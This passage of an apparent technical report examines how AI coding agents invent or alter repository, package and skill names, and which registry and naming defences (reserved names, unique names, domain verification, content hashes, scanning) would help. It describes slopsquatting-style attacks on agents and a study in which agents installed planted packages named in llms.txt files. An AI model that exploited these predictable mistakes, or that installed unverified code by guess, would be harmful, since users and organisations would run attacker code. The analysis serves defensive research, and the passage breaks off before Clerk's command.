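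### Three kinds of uniqueness

People can mean at least three things by a unique name, and registries already provide some of them.

A registry has **unique identifiers** if each full identifier leads to one resource. GitHub has this property because no two repositories can have the same combination of owner and name. But different owners can use the same repository name, so kavishdevar/librepods and librepods/librepods can both exist.

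**Unique short names** are a stronger requirement. Once an owner has used a repository name, no other owner can use it, so if the registry contains both (o₁, r) and (o₂, r), then o₁ and o₂ must be the same owner. GitHub doesn't require this, but PyPI does because a package's identifier there is just its short name.

With **unique phrases**, every phrase a user might use to ask for a resource would lead only to that resource. "LibrePods", "librepod" and "that AirPods program for Android" would all have to lead to kavishdevar/librepods. A registry can't guarantee this, because it doesn't control how people talk or which words a model drops.

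None of the attacks requires two resources to share a full identifier. GitHub's short names aren't unique, so in the LibrePods attack a stranger can reuse the repository name under another owner. Phrases aren't unique either, so a stranger can attack skill-vetter by registering the shortened name "vetter".

### What the two proposals would change

Spira and colleagues describe two ways to make repository names unique. A registry could abolish owner namespaces, so the whole identifier would be "librepods". Or it could keep the owner names but forbid two owners from using the same repository name.

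The two rules have different results when an agent doesn't know the owner. Without owner names, the model has nothing to guess. It copies the name the user typed, which only one repository has. If the registry keeps owner names, the model still has to supply one and may write librepods/librepods. The command then fails because only kavishdevar can have a repository called librepods. The user is safe but doesn't have the program yet, so the agent has to search or guess again.

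Either rule would have blocked most of the wrong addresses for LibrePods. When Spira and colleagues asked six models for the project's clone command, the ten most common wrong addresses made up about 74 per cent of all answers. Addresses with the right repository name but the wrong owner made up 72 of those 74 percentage points.

Models sometimes change the repository name too, and a rule about exact names doesn't apply in those cases. When asked for ui-tars-desktop, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave tarscloud/tarsdesktop in 66 per cent of its answers. In Cursor's command-line tool, Sonnet 4.5 answered 29 per cent of requests for LibrePods with adolfintel/openpods. Models might copy names more faithfully if they didn't also have to produce an owner, but Spira and colleagues didn't test this.

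A common word such as Kronos is a harder case. The Kronos in the study dates from July 2025, and an older project would probably have claimed the name before then. The newer project would need a different name, but people who had heard of it as Kronos would keep calling it that. An agent asked to clone Kronos would then fetch the older project, with no error message or list of candidates to suggest a mistake. Under GitHub's present rules, Gemini CLI gave no address in 68 per cent of its Kronos runs, and it never gave one that an attacker could have registered. For this name, requiring uniqueness could cause an agent to fetch the wrong program where it now fails harmlessly.

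Unique names would help more with antigravity-manager, where searching failed because other projects use the same name. If the registry had allowed only one project to use it, an exact match in the search results would have identified a single project. The others would presumably have chosen similar names, though, so users could still confuse them.

Forks are a practical obstacle to unique names. A fork is a copy of a repository in another person's account, and programmers routinely make one to propose a change to the original. A GitHub fork normally keeps the original's name. Both proposals would forbid that, so GitHub would have to rename every fork or exempt forks from the rule. A simple exemption would bring the problem back, because a stranger with the account librepods could fork the real project and then edit the files.

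An exemption for forks could still work if agents treated them differently. GitHub labels a fork with the project it came from, so an application could read the label and offer the user the original. The registry would keep refusing copies without the label. Both GitHub and the application makers would have to make changes for this to work. Spira and colleagues don't discuss forks.

Neither rule affects **vetter**. It is a different string from skill-vetter, so it stays free however strictly the registry enforces uniqueness.

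### Registries that already have unique names

ClawHub comes close to a real-world test of the second proposal. It keeps owner names, as in spclaudehome/skill-vetter, but the part after the slash is unique across the registry, so nobody else can publish a skill-vetter. OpenClaw still went wrong because it changed the names before looking them up. The shortened name "vetter" was unclaimed, as were the shortened names of three other skills in the test.

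ClawHub's display names are not unique, and making them unique would not be enough, because the agent would still have to turn the title "DuckDuckGo Web Search" into the identifier ddg-web-search. ClawHub could instead derive each identifier from the title by a fixed rule, such as lower-case letters with hyphens between the words. For five of the seven skills with mismatched names, that rule gives the identifier that OpenClaw tried, so those guesses would be correct. This would work only if titles were unique too, since two skills with the same title would otherwise get the same identifier. The rule also wouldn't stop the agent from dropping the word "skill".

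Packages provide the strongest evidence against relying on uniqueness. Names on PyPI are unique, as are npm's unscoped names, which have no owner part. Yet the leading models tested in 2026 invented between 3.6 and 5 per cent of their package names. Uniqueness prevents a second person from taking a name that is in use, but an invented name usually isn't in use. There are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) possible names of ten lower-case letters, while PyPI had 706,618 names of any length when researchers listed them. Most of the unused strings are gibberish, but many are plausible combinations of real words, like react-codeshift.

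The large package studies don't show that unique names would fail for a request like "clone librepods". Those studies gave models programming tasks, so the model had to choose the packages itself. A user who types "clone librepods" has already chosen, and the model only has to copy the name. ClawHub's results are stronger evidence that uniqueness could fail for such requests, because the users there supplied a correct or nearly correct name and the agent altered it.

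Unique names would still prevent one kind of attack that is important on GitHub, in which someone copies a project's exact name under another owner. In 40 of the 60 pairings of a recent project with a model, the model at least sometimes repeated the project's name as the owner. Anyone can predict that mistake without querying a model. Either proposal would prevent a stranger from exploiting it once the real project existed.

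The protection also applies only within the registry. Some chat assistants gave npm or pip commands for installing skill-vetter, and ClawHub can't prevent a stranger from publishing a package with that name on npm or PyPI. For a name to be unique everywhere, the registries would have to share a list of names or agree on a common naming system.

### First claims, disputes and renaming

When names include the owner, two developers can each have a project called "atlas", so it matters little who uses the word first. Flat names, which have no owner part, reward people who collect names early, because the first person to claim "atlas" gets it and can keep it without publishing anything useful.

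Requiring repository names to be globally unique could also make squatting worse. Suppose a developer announces a project before creating its repository, and a stranger claims the name first. With owner-based names, the developer can still publish under their own account, and an agent that searches can find it. If names must be globally unique, the stranger has the only repository with that name, and even a user or agent that copies the name exactly gets the wrong code.

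Someone then has to decide who should have the name. Sonatype, which runs the public Java package registry Maven Central, doesn't let people claim a namespace just because it is unused. Its *Why are namespaces tied to DNS (or repository hosts)?* explains that an organisation could otherwise find a stranger publishing in its name and send a trademark or copyright complaint, which the registry's small team would have to spend time handling. GitHub would face similar disputes over popular words.

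Applying either rule to existing repositories would be very disruptive. GitHub has hundreds of millions of them, and of the many that share a name such as "website" or "docs", only one could keep it. Old addresses appear in manuals, build scripts and other projects' lists of dependencies, so GitHub would have to redirect them for years. Models trained on those pages would also keep giving the old addresses. The rule would therefore create many outdated identifiers, and each would be dangerous if GitHub ever let someone else claim it.

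GitHub could avoid most of this by applying the second proposal only to new repositories. Existing duplicates would stay, including any malicious ones, but nobody could create a new copy of a trending project under the same name. The rule would still inconvenience other users. A student couldn't name a repository "homework" if someone else already had, and rejecting a name might reveal that a private repository uses it. A registry could reduce these problems by protecting only the names of well-known projects.

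Owner names are also useful in themselves. Sonatype points out that they show which packages come from the same publisher and should work together. They also protect names the publisher hasn't used yet. If npm abolished namespaces, strangers could register the four invented names that now fall inside the Ember developers' namespace.

### Names tied to web domains

A registry can rely on the domain system, which already gives each domain to one holder, instead of judging who deserves a name. Maven Central does this with reversed domain names. Whoever controls example.com can publish under com.example or anything below it, such as com.example.testsupport, according to Sonatype's *Register a Namespace*.

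The publisher asks for the namespace, receives a verification key, and adds the key as a text record to the domain's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domains. Only someone who controls the domain can add this record, so Sonatype approves the namespace when it finds the key. Sonatype's *Why do I need to verify project ownership?* describes the aim as stopping impersonators of organisations such as Apache or Google from publishing fake packages. In September 2021, Sonatype stopped accepting a redirect from the domain to a personal page on a code-hosting site as proof, according to its *Central Repository Changelog* (2021).

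Publishers without a domain can use an account on GitHub, GitLab, Gitee or Bitbucket. A GitHub user called alice gets the namespace io.github.alice, usually automatically if she signs up through GitHub.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool servers, has an official registry whose documentation sets out similar naming rules. A publisher who logs in through GitHub must use a name such as io.github.alice/weather-server. A publisher who proves control of example.com, through a DNS record or a file on the website, uses a name starting with com.example instead. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, so an ordinary member can't overwrite its servers. The registry is still in preview, and its operators warn that they may change the rules or erase data.

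These systems make it hard to impersonate a famous organisation. A stranger can't prove control of google.com, so an agent looking for a Google package can safely reject any package outside Google's namespaces. The agent still has to know which domain is Google's, but that is much easier than knowing who owns a week-old project.

Globally unique names would do little for LibrePods. Its developer could publish as io.github.kavishdevar/librepods, but a stranger who controls the GitHub account librepods could publish as io.github.librepods/librepods and pass the same verification. A model that guesses "librepods" as the owner on GitHub may well make the same guess in these names. If the namespace came from a website's domain instead, the model could invent a domain, and a stranger could register it.

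A domain costs too little to deter a determined attacker. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, note that a customer can try out some domains for as little as 10 US cents and return them within a few days. If the package registry checks domain ownership only once, the customer keeps the namespace after returning the domain. The researchers found little sign of this on Maven Central. Of 3,998 namespaces whose domain registration had ended, only eight had domains that lasted no longer than the five-day return period.

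#### When the domain changes hands

A namespace can remain in use after its publisher has lost the domain. Sonatype tells publishers that they may delete the text record once it has verified them, so they keep their access without it. To see how often namespaces remain after their domains lapse, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues examined 31,853 domain-based namespaces on Maven Central. They combined registration records with daily observations of the domain system and counted a domain as lapsed if, for example, it disappeared for at least 80 days.

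By March 2026, the domain registrations behind 4,842 namespaces (15.2 per cent) had ended. The end date is known for 4,053 of these namespaces, and 547 of them received new package versions after that date. In 214 cases, new versions appeared after someone had registered the domain again.

Those 214 cases are only possible attacks. A publisher may have forgotten to renew a domain and then bought it back, or kept using an old account after someone else bought the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues say telling these cases apart would require comparing the packages' signing keys and contents. The true number of namespaces with a new domain owner may be higher, because the method can't detect a domain sold without a fresh registration.

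To limit takeovers, Sonatype requires a person to review any transfer of a namespace it has already verified. In 2024 it announced that it had disabled accounts associated with expired domains. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues still found namespaces associated with expired domains that had new releases as recently as 2026, and they question whether manual review could stop a well-resourced attacker.

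How often a system checks the domain makes a large difference. The researchers compared Maven Central with website certificates, which let a browser confirm it has reached the right domain, and with the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which connects names to cryptocurrency wallets. ENS has two ways of linking a web domain to a wallet.

| System | When it checks control of the domain | Links that outlived the domain registration |
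|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Once | 15.2% |
| ENS, links stored on the blockchain | Once | About 24% |
| Website certificates for new domains | At issue; the certificate later expires | About 2.7% |
| ENS, links stored in DNS | At every use | None, by design |

The percentages aren't a controlled comparison, because the researchers watched certificates for six months while Maven Central's packages go back some 20 years. But the last row follows from the design. If the owner removes the DNS record, the link stops working once its saved copies expire, usually within minutes. None of the more than 10,000 such links that have lost their record since late 2025 still works.

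Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recommend checking at every use, with expiry dates as the next best option. If packages were checked at every download, an old but widely used library would become unavailable to every program that downloads it when its author let a domain lapse. A registry could instead check before accepting each new version and leave the old versions available. The tool-server registry's process is close to this, because it looks up the publisher's current DNS record or website file at login.

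A fresh check still doesn't distinguish a domain's new owner from its old one. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues therefore recommend a second safeguard, such as a private key that the original publisher keeps. Someone who bought the expired domain could then start a new collection of packages but couldn't publish updates to the existing packages.

### A shared naming service for agents

Registries could also agree to use one naming service. *AgentDNS* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for agents and tools that an agent calls over the internet. It doesn't cover repositories or packages that an agent downloads, but a naming service for those could work in much the same way.

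Every name in AgentDNS has the form agentdns://org/category/name. An organisation registers and goes through verification, then chooses a category and name for each service. Categories can have several levels, such as academic/nlp/summarization. A central root server stores the names along with each service's current network address, abilities and price.

An agent that already has a service's name can ask the root server for the latest details, so the service can move to a new address without breaking old references. This wouldn't help if the organisation abandoned the name itself and someone else was allowed to take it.

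An agent that doesn't know a service's name describes what it needs in ordinary language. The root server compares that description with those of the registered services and returns several candidates. Each has a unique name, but the agent must still choose among them. If publishers write the services' descriptions, they can tailor them to likely requests, as on ClawHub.

Besides centralising names, AgentDNS passes each call on to the service, handles logins and collects payment, which gives it some control. Its operator could cut off a malicious service for every user at once. But a fault or break-in at the root server could also affect every user, and competing companies would have to trust one operator with their traffic and billing. Even a careful operator could verify only that an organisation is what it claims to be, not that it is the one the user had in mind.

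### Identifiers computed from content

The schemes so far all let someone claim a name before anyone knows what they will put there. A content-derived identifier makes this impossible. It is a hash of the resource's own files. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the identifier of a file x is

id(x) = SHA-256(x),

a number usually written as 64 letters and digits.

Naming files by their SHA-256 hash almost completely removes the danger of invented identifiers. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷. If a registry held a billion files and a model made up a hash at random, the chance of matching any of them would be about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Knowing which wrong hash a model often produces wouldn't help an attacker, who would have to create a file with that exact hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. The wrong hash would lead to an error when the model first wrote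 it and every time after that.

But people can't remember or say a 64-character hash. A user will still ask for LibrePods, and something will have to connect that name to the right hash. If the agent finds the hash through a search, it may get the hash of a lookalike, and the lookalike's files will match it. Telling the real project from the copy therefore depends on whatever list supplies the hashes, rather than on the registry's list of names.

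Updates cause a second difficulty, because every new version has a new identifier. The old identifier still leads to the old version, even if that version has a known security flaw. A publisher can avoid this by using a hash of their public key as the identifier and signing each release with the matching private key. Users can then accept new versions from the same publisher. But the publisher has to protect the private key, and if they lose it, they may have to start again under a new identifier.

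### Zooko's triangle

The programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn described this pattern of trade-offs in 2001. He argued that a naming system can have any two of three desirable properties but not all three. People now call the idea Zooko's triangle. The properties are:

- readable: people can remember the name and say it to each other
- secure: the name leads only to the resource of its rightful holder
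- decentralised: no single authority decides who holds which name

A hash is secure and needs no authority, but it isn't readable. Full identifiers on GitHub and PyPI are readable and reasonably secure, but one organisation controls each list. Domain-based names rely on the domain name system, which many companies run together under one central root.

Short repository names on GitHub are readable, and each owner can choose them without asking anyone. Because owners choose independently, the short name "librepods" alone doesn't lead securely to one project. The two proposals by Spira and colleagues would make short names more secure by removing that independence, which would cause the disputes, lost forks and renaming.

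Wilcox-O'Hearn's claim is a rule of thumb, and supporters of blockchain naming systems such as ENS cite them as a counterexample. These systems have readable names, and no single company keeps the list. But if the first person to claim a name gets it, the system protects a squatter's claim as reliably as anyone else's. Whether that counts as secure depends on whether a squatter can be the "rightful holder" of a name.

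A private address book avoids part of the conflict. Once a user has confirmed that "librepods" means kavishdevar/librepods, the application can save the pair and use it for every later request. The short name is then readable and secure for that user, and no outside authority has to approve it. A company could share such a list among its developers. Someone still has to choose the right project the first time and update the list when a project moves.

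The triangle also leaves out the mistake agents make most often, which is writing the wrong name. A system can resolve every name securely to its holder and still deliver the wrong code if the model makes this mistake. The table compares the schemes on the four ways an agent can reach the wrong resource.

| Scheme | Invented identifier | Outdated name | Dangling reference | Lookalike in search results |
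|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and short name, as on GitHub | Dangerous if a stranger can register the invented owner | Dangerous if the registry reissues the name | Dangerous if the missing name is free | Can copy the short name exactly |
| Flat unique names, as on PyPI | Blocks exact-name copies; altered and made-up names stay free | Dangerous if the registry reissues the name | Dangerous if the missing name is free | Needs a different name |
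| Owner names kept, but no second use of a repository name | A wrong owner leads to an error; altered names stay free | Dangerous if the registry reissues the name | Dangerous if the missing name is free | Needs a different name |
| Domain-verified names | Dangerous if a stranger can get the invented domain or account | Dangerous if the domain lapses and control passes to a stranger | Dangerous if a stranger can get the domain or account | Can copy the short name, but not a well-known publisher's namespace |
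| Shared service such as AgentDNS | Dangerous if a stranger can pass verification under the invented name | Finds a service's new address; dangerous if the name is reissued | Dangerous if a stranger can claim the missing name | Can still rank first |
| Content-derived identifiers | Leads to an error | Leads to the old version, flaws included | Only the original files can fill it | Has a valid identifier of its own |

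## What can registries do short of renaming everything?

A registry can keep its naming rules and still deal with the most dangerous names one by one. Spira and colleagues suggest defensive registration, in which registries register names likely to be used by mistake before strangers do. Registries can also refuse names that resemble well-known ones, reserve official namespaces for their owners, stop reissuing old names and inspect what people upload. Blocking a name takes a registry almost no effort, but choosing which names to block is difficult because some people will have good reasons for wanting them.

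### Reserving likely wrong names

A registry that reserves librepods/librepods can make the address return an error or redirect visitors to kavishdevar/librepods. Spira and colleagues propose the redirect, which gives the user the right program even though the model generated the wrong owner name.

How much this would help depends on how often models repeat the same mistake. In each of the ten recent projects in the study, the most common invented address made up 9 to 35 per cent of the wrong answers, and the top five made up 24 to 84 per cent. The 84 per cent figure, for ui-tars-desktop, may be too high, because the paper's ranking for that project lists the real address first.

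A registry can't realistically reserve every address that models might give, since each model gave about 30 different addresses per recent project on average, and 91 in one case. But many of these addresses name existing accounts, which a newcomer can't register, so the registry doesn't need to reserve those.

It is better to measure reservations against the 1,602 answers that named an owner anyone could have registered. For five of the ten projects, the most common answer was one of these available addresses. Those five addresses account for roughly 900 answers, so reserving them would have covered about 56 per cent of the answers an attacker could have used. For each of the other five projects, the most common available address ranked between seventh and tenth, so neither a registry that reserved it nor an attacker who registered it would catch many requests.

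Reservation looks even more effective for skills, because the mistakes vary less. Of 40 attempts to install skill-vetter, 38 used the name "vetter". In the test of 14 skills, reserving 14 names would have covered all 127 installations that went to an unregistered identifier, although the researchers had picked skills with awkward names.

To block this attack, GitHub could let someone use the account name "librepods" but not create a repository called librepods in it. The project's own developer is the person most likely to want that address, because they may later move the project to an account named after it. GitHub would therefore need a way to release the address to them.

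Redirects have other drawbacks. Several projects are called antigravity-manager, so the registry would have to choose one as the target of a redirect from antigravity-manager/antigravity-manager. An error at least gives the agent a reason to search or ask. Redirects also make wrong addresses work, so people and agents will copy those addresses into documentation, where later models may learn them. The registry would then have to maintain the redirect indefinitely, because dropping it would leave many references to an address that a stranger could claim.

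Reserving web domains is far more expensive, because someone has to register each one and renew it every year. If each domain costs 10 US dollars a year, reserving the invented domains that Unit 42 found would cost up to about 876,000 dollars a year using the smaller count of 87,630, or 2.5 million using the larger count of 250,000. Covering other models and brands would add to the cost.

### Keeping the list current

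A list of reserved names goes out of date as new projects become popular. Attackers can read GitHub's public page of trending projects and guess which names models will get wrong. But GitHub compiles that page, so it could reserve a project's predictable wrong addresses before listing it there.

The list also has to change with the models. Of the 1,616 different addresses that Spira and colleagues collected, only 18 were both available to register and produced by two or more models. Many other wrong addresses came from only one model, so a list based on current models will miss some of the mistakes that later models make. Old entries have to stay for a while, because people keep using older models after a newer one gets the address right.

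Registries could find many of these names without querying any model. When an agent tries to clone a repository that doesn't exist, GitHub's servers receive the request. If a missing address suddenly gets hundreds of requests while a project of the same name is trending, GitHub has good reason to reserve it. Records of these requests reflect the models and prompts that people actually use. They would miss a wrong command that a chat assistant gave but nobody ran, and a rare mistake might not stand out from ordinary typos.

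Publishing the list would help other registries but also attackers, since a name blocked on ClawHub may be free on npm. Some invented package names were accidentally published with no detectable effect on registrations, but that test was too small to be reassuring. Registries could share new entries privately and publish them after each registry has had time to act. They can't keep individual entries secret for long, because anyone can test a name by trying to register it.

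### Refusing names that are too similar

Some package registries already reject near-copies of existing names. npm refuses a new unscoped name that differs from an existing one only in its punctuation, and PyPI treats easily confused characters, such as the letter o and zero, as the same. These rules were a response to typosquatting. They also help with invented package names, many of which are close to real ones.

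Skills need a different kind of check. The table applies three possible rules to the 14 wrong identifiers in the main ClawHub test by Spira and colleagues. The last column counts the trials in which OpenClaw chose an identifier that the rule would have blocked.

| ClawHub refuses a new identifier if it | Wrong identifiers blocked | Trials covered |
|---|---|---|
| is within four single-character changes of the real identifier | 0 of 14 | 0 of 127 |
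| matches the real identifier once "skill", "install" and "setup" are removed | 7 of 14 | 57 of 127 |
| matches the real skill's display name, written in lower case with hyphens | 5 of 14 | 50 of 127 |

An ordinary misspelling filter would have caught nothing. Shortening skill-vetter to "vetter" removes six characters, and a filter loose enough to flag that would also reject a huge number of unrelated names. The other two rules together would have covered 107 of the 127 trials. They would probably do worse on other skills, though, because it is easy to write rules that fit mistakes one has already seen.

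These rules would also block reasonable requests. Another skill in the test was called skill-factory, so the second rule would stop anyone from publishing an unrelated skill as "factory". Display names aren't unique, which is a problem for the third rule. In one search the researchers recorded, three of the top ten skills had the display name "Stock Screener", so the rule would prevent any newcomer from using stock-screener.

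ClawHub could limit such refusals by comparing new names only with those of popular skills. It could also compare the files. A person should review a new skill if it has a similar name and copies someone else's files, but one with original content could go ahead after the usual checks. The copies the researchers published would have been easy to spot this way, although an attacker could write new files.

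Publishers can now also copy a name exactly. When Spira and colleagues tested ClawHub, each skill's identifier was unique across the registry. By November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation, different publishers' skills could share an identifier, and the owner's name was needed to tell them apart. This brings ClawHub's naming closer to GitHub's. According to the same documentation, an exact match with the query raises a skill's position in search results, while popularity has only a small effect. A stranger's skill with the right name could therefore compete with a much more popular original.

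### Protecting official namespaces

A registry can protect many of an organisation's names at once by reserving a namespace for it. On npm, only members of an organisation can publish under its scope, the part of a package name that starts with @ and identifies the owner. Strangers therefore can't register names that models invent within that scope.

ClawHub uses the same format for plugins, which are add-ons that can run code inside an agent. In June 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that the registry hadn't applied the rule consistently. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes 23 code-running plugins, including @openclaw/security-gate, that used the official scopes @openclaw or @clawhub but belonged to unrelated accounts. ClawHub listed 1,508 plugins at the time, of which 557 had a scope, so these 23 made up about 4 per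 cent of the scoped plugins.

Manifold reviewed all 23 by hand and found no malicious code. But a user who followed security advice by checking the publisher before installing would have found the names reassuring. An agent that trusted everything under @openclaw would also have accepted the plugins.

In May, OpenClaw's documentation already told publishers that ClawHub rejects a plugin if its scope doesn't match its owner. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* traces the failure to already published packages, because ClawHub hadn't reserved all of their scopes. A registry that introduces such a rule therefore also has to check its existing packages and rename or transfer those that break it.

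Help Net Security also reports that ClawHub made changes after the disclosure. The current guide, OpenClaw's *Publishing*, still applies the matching rule to new releases and explains how to transfer an existing package that has the right scope but the wrong owner. The transfer requires administrator access to both accounts. If the rightful owner lacks that access, ClawHub's staff have to decide.

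OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes a process for handling disputed names. The claimant opens a public request with evidence, such as the project's release history, an official website or control of the same name on npm or PyPI. Staff may then reserve the name, transfer it, hide the disputed listing, redirect it to another one or refuse the claim.

This process can settle cases that no automatic rule could, but it takes staff time and starts only after someone notices a problem. A wrong name for a newly popular project could cause harm before anyone files a claim. The evidence can also be unreliable, since a squatter may have taken the same name on npm first.

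PyPI package names don't include an owner, so an organisation has no scope to protect. PEP 752, a proposal from 2024, would let an organisation reserve a name prefix. Google, for example, could ask to be the only publisher of new packages whose names start with "google-cloud-". The proposal was still a draft in 2025. It would leave existing packages with that prefix in place, so users couldn't assume every package with the prefix was official.

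### Retiring old names

Registries can reserve invented names to handle addresses that never worked. They can also protect old references to a name that used to be correct by never giving that name to anyone else.

GitHub permanently retires a repository's combination of owner and repository name if people cloned it more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted their account. A stranger may take the old account name but can't recreate the repository there.

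The threshold doesn't protect projects that have few users when their owner's account closes but still appear in old tutorials. Models learn from those tutorials, so they may recommend a project long after people have stopped cloning it. Someone who takes the old account name can also publish other repositories under it and benefit from the previous owner's reputation. Retiring the account name itself would prevent both problems, but it would make a name permanently unavailable every time someone closed an account.

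Hugging Face, a registry for AI models, identifies a model by its author and model name, much as GitHub identifies a repository. In 2025, Unit 42 showed the risk of letting people reuse these names. Once an author had deleted their account, someone else could register the author's name and publish a different model at the old address. Unit 42 did this with names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still referred to, and its own code ran when it deployed the models there. The addresses had been correct when they were added to the services, so nobody had to invent or misspell one for this to work.

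According to OpenClaw, ClawHub redirects old skill identifiers to the current skill after an owner renames or merges skills, so existing links keep working while the owner stays the same. ClawHub's claims process also lets someone ask for a name held by a deleted or inactive account. Granting the request may be fair, but agents that still use the old name would then receive the new owner's files. ClawHub could make the new owner start with a different identifier, or warn existing users before they install an update from a new publisher.

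Registries should be especially reluctant to reissue the names of removed malicious packages, because models still recommend some of them. npm usually replaces a malicious package with an empty placeholder, so an agent that requests that name gets a package that does nothing.

### Checking who publishes

Registries can also make it harder to publish under a throwaway identity. ClawHub requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old, according to its documentation. The rule slows down someone who creates hundreds of accounts after a project becomes popular. It does little against an attacker who opens one account in advance and uses it to publish many skills.

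Trusted publishing gives stronger evidence of where a package came from. According to OpenClaw, a plugin's manager links the package to a GitHub repository and to the file that controls its automated release process. When that process publishes a new version, GitHub supplies a short-lived proof of which repository and file it used, and ClawHub checks both against its records. The developer doesn't have to store a long-lasting password in the repository, where someone could steal it.

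But the developer has to publish the package in the ordinary way before setting up trusted publishing, so the proof doesn't apply to the first release, which is when a squatter claims the name. A squatter can also link the package to their own repository and pass every later check. Trusted publishing mainly protects against forged updates for users who already have the right package.

An agent could help a new user by comparing the linked repository with one it found independently. For example, the comparison would show a mismatch if a plugin claimed to come from a well-known project but linked to a stranger's repository. The registry can supply the link, but the application has to make the comparison.

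### Scanning uploads

ClawHub relies heavily on scanning. In its reply to Spira and colleagues on 16 May 2026, it argued that registering a wrong name isn't enough for an attack, because automated reviews and download restrictions block malicious releases. Unit 42 reports that the main scanners from February to May were VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and ClawHub's own ClawScan. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that Nvidia would help with screening.

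ClawHub was changing the system while defending it. According to its release notes for 18 May, *0.16.0* (2026), ClawHub moved ClawScan's judgement of new uploads to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and stopped using VirusTotal's results to decide whether to block a release. It also began trusting verified @openclaw plugins by default. That is safe only if the registry checks who owns each plugin, and Manifold's report a month later showed that outsiders owned some names in that namespace.

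Unlike reserving names, scanning can catch malware under a name nobody predicted. ClawHub also keeps new plugin releases out of its public listings until the checks finish, so a slow scan delays the publisher instead of exposing users. But Spira and colleagues cite research showing that malicious uploads can evade these scanners.

The researchers never uploaded the attack code, so their own experiments don't show how well the scanners work. The high success rates for the planted code therefore apply only if an attacker could get a similar file past the registry.

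A scanner also can't detect that a harmless skill is the wrong one. A harmless skill called "vetter" would rightly pass, but a user who wanted skill-vetter would still get different software. Scan results only help if applications use them. OpenClaw documents an optional search setting that hides skills marked as suspicious, so an application that leaves it off may still show those skills to its agent.

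### ClawHub's planned measures

In the same reply, ClawHub listed four improvements it was considering. By November 2026, the registry and the OpenClaw application had adopted parts of the plan.

| Measure under consideration in May | What ClawHub or OpenClaw documented later |
|---|---|
| Reserve high-risk alternative names | Staff can reserve a name after reviewing a claim |
| Check new skills for names close to existing ones | The publishing guide mentions name validation but no check for similar names |
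| Handle alternative names better | Old identifiers lead to the current skill after a rename or merger |
| Search and verify details before installation | The application shows the publisher and security result before installation, and suggests a search if a skill is missing |

The last row comes from OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the notes for an August release. Before installing a skill, the application now shows the exact version and a result of Safe, Review or Blocked. It refuses to install a blocked release. For a Review result, it displays the warning in the same confirmation step as any other installation. It also keeps track of the chosen publisher during installation, which matters now that two skills can have the same identifier.

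These changes would sometimes help with a request for skill-vetter. If the agent shortened the name to "vetter" and nobody had registered that name, the application would suggest a search, which might lead to the right skill. If a stranger had registered "vetter" and the scanners had approved it, the user would see the stranger's name next to a Safe result. Only a user who knew that spclaudehome publishes the real skill would have a reason to stop.

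## What can the owners of software and websites do?

A project's owners can do a good deal to steer agents to the right resource because they know its correct address, while models often have to guess it and registries can't always tell an original from a copy. Owners can also steer agents to the wrong resource, because agents follow official documentation closely and some of it contains dangling references, which are names of packages or domains that nobody has registered. In 2026, researchers found such references on 120 company websites. They published packages under some of the unregistered names, and coding agents inside large companies installed them.

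### Documentation written for AI systems

The researchers looked at a file called llms.txt, which many sites publish for AI systems to read. Jeremy Howard of the company Answer.AI proposed the format in September 2024, according to rud.is (2026), and it isn't an official internet standard. The file has a title, a one-paragraph summary and a list of links with short descriptions. A companion file, llms-full.txt, contains the full text of the linked pages. An agent that has to set up a company's software can read these files instead of the whole site.

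Plugins produced two thirds of the 584,107 llms.txt files examined in Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). If a plugin builds the file from the site's existing pages, it will also copy any wrong install command in the manual.

Mistakes in these files can last a long time. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* points out that visitors don't see llms.txt in their browsers, so its owner easily forgets to update it. Webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined 110 hosting-industry domains that publish the file and found that none had a control that would detect a change to it.

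### The llms.txt study

The researchers, who work at an Israeli start-up, scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, big technology companies and the Fortune 500. They found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files, Schneier on Security reports. Of these files, 120 pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Each was on a different site, so the problem affected about 2 per cent of the domains.

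To test whether agents would act on the files, the researchers registered a handful of the missing names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, the server received a connection from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, from other Fortune 500 companies and start-ups.

Security companies also run new packages automatically to inspect them, so a response doesn't prove that an agent was responsible. But the researchers' packages recorded the chain of programs that had started each installation, and those records showed that Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved. The few dozen responses can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and ignored the commands.

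Reports of the study differ on some figures. Tom's Hardware, which identifies the start-up as Pandex, gives 8,565 files, 237 bad references and a first response after four minutes. Xakep, a Russian computer-security magazine, gives 8,265 files and 227 references. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* gives the same figures as Xakep and explains that the 227 include both packages and domains. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Xakep took its account from the technology site Ars Technica and Mondo may have done the same.

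The two times are compatible if the first response of any kind came after four minutes and the first from a Fortune 500 company came later in the hour. The counts each differ by a single digit, which looks like a copying error or a small recount. With either total, between 1.4 and 1.5 per cent of the files had a dangling reference.

The missing packages belonged on six registries, including npm, PyPI and RubyGems. Some of the domains had expired. Others were subdomains that former customers of hosting services such as Netlify and Vercel had left behind, and anyone could claim them.

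TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes including human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that an AI made up. Tom's Hardware adds that writers sometimes use a temporary name for a new product and never correct it.

### Clerk's missing package

In at least one case, a stranger had registered the missing name before the researchers reported it. Clerk sells software that handles log-ins and user accounts. Its documentation describes a tool that adds missing log-in checks to a customer's code, and it used to give this command for running the tool:

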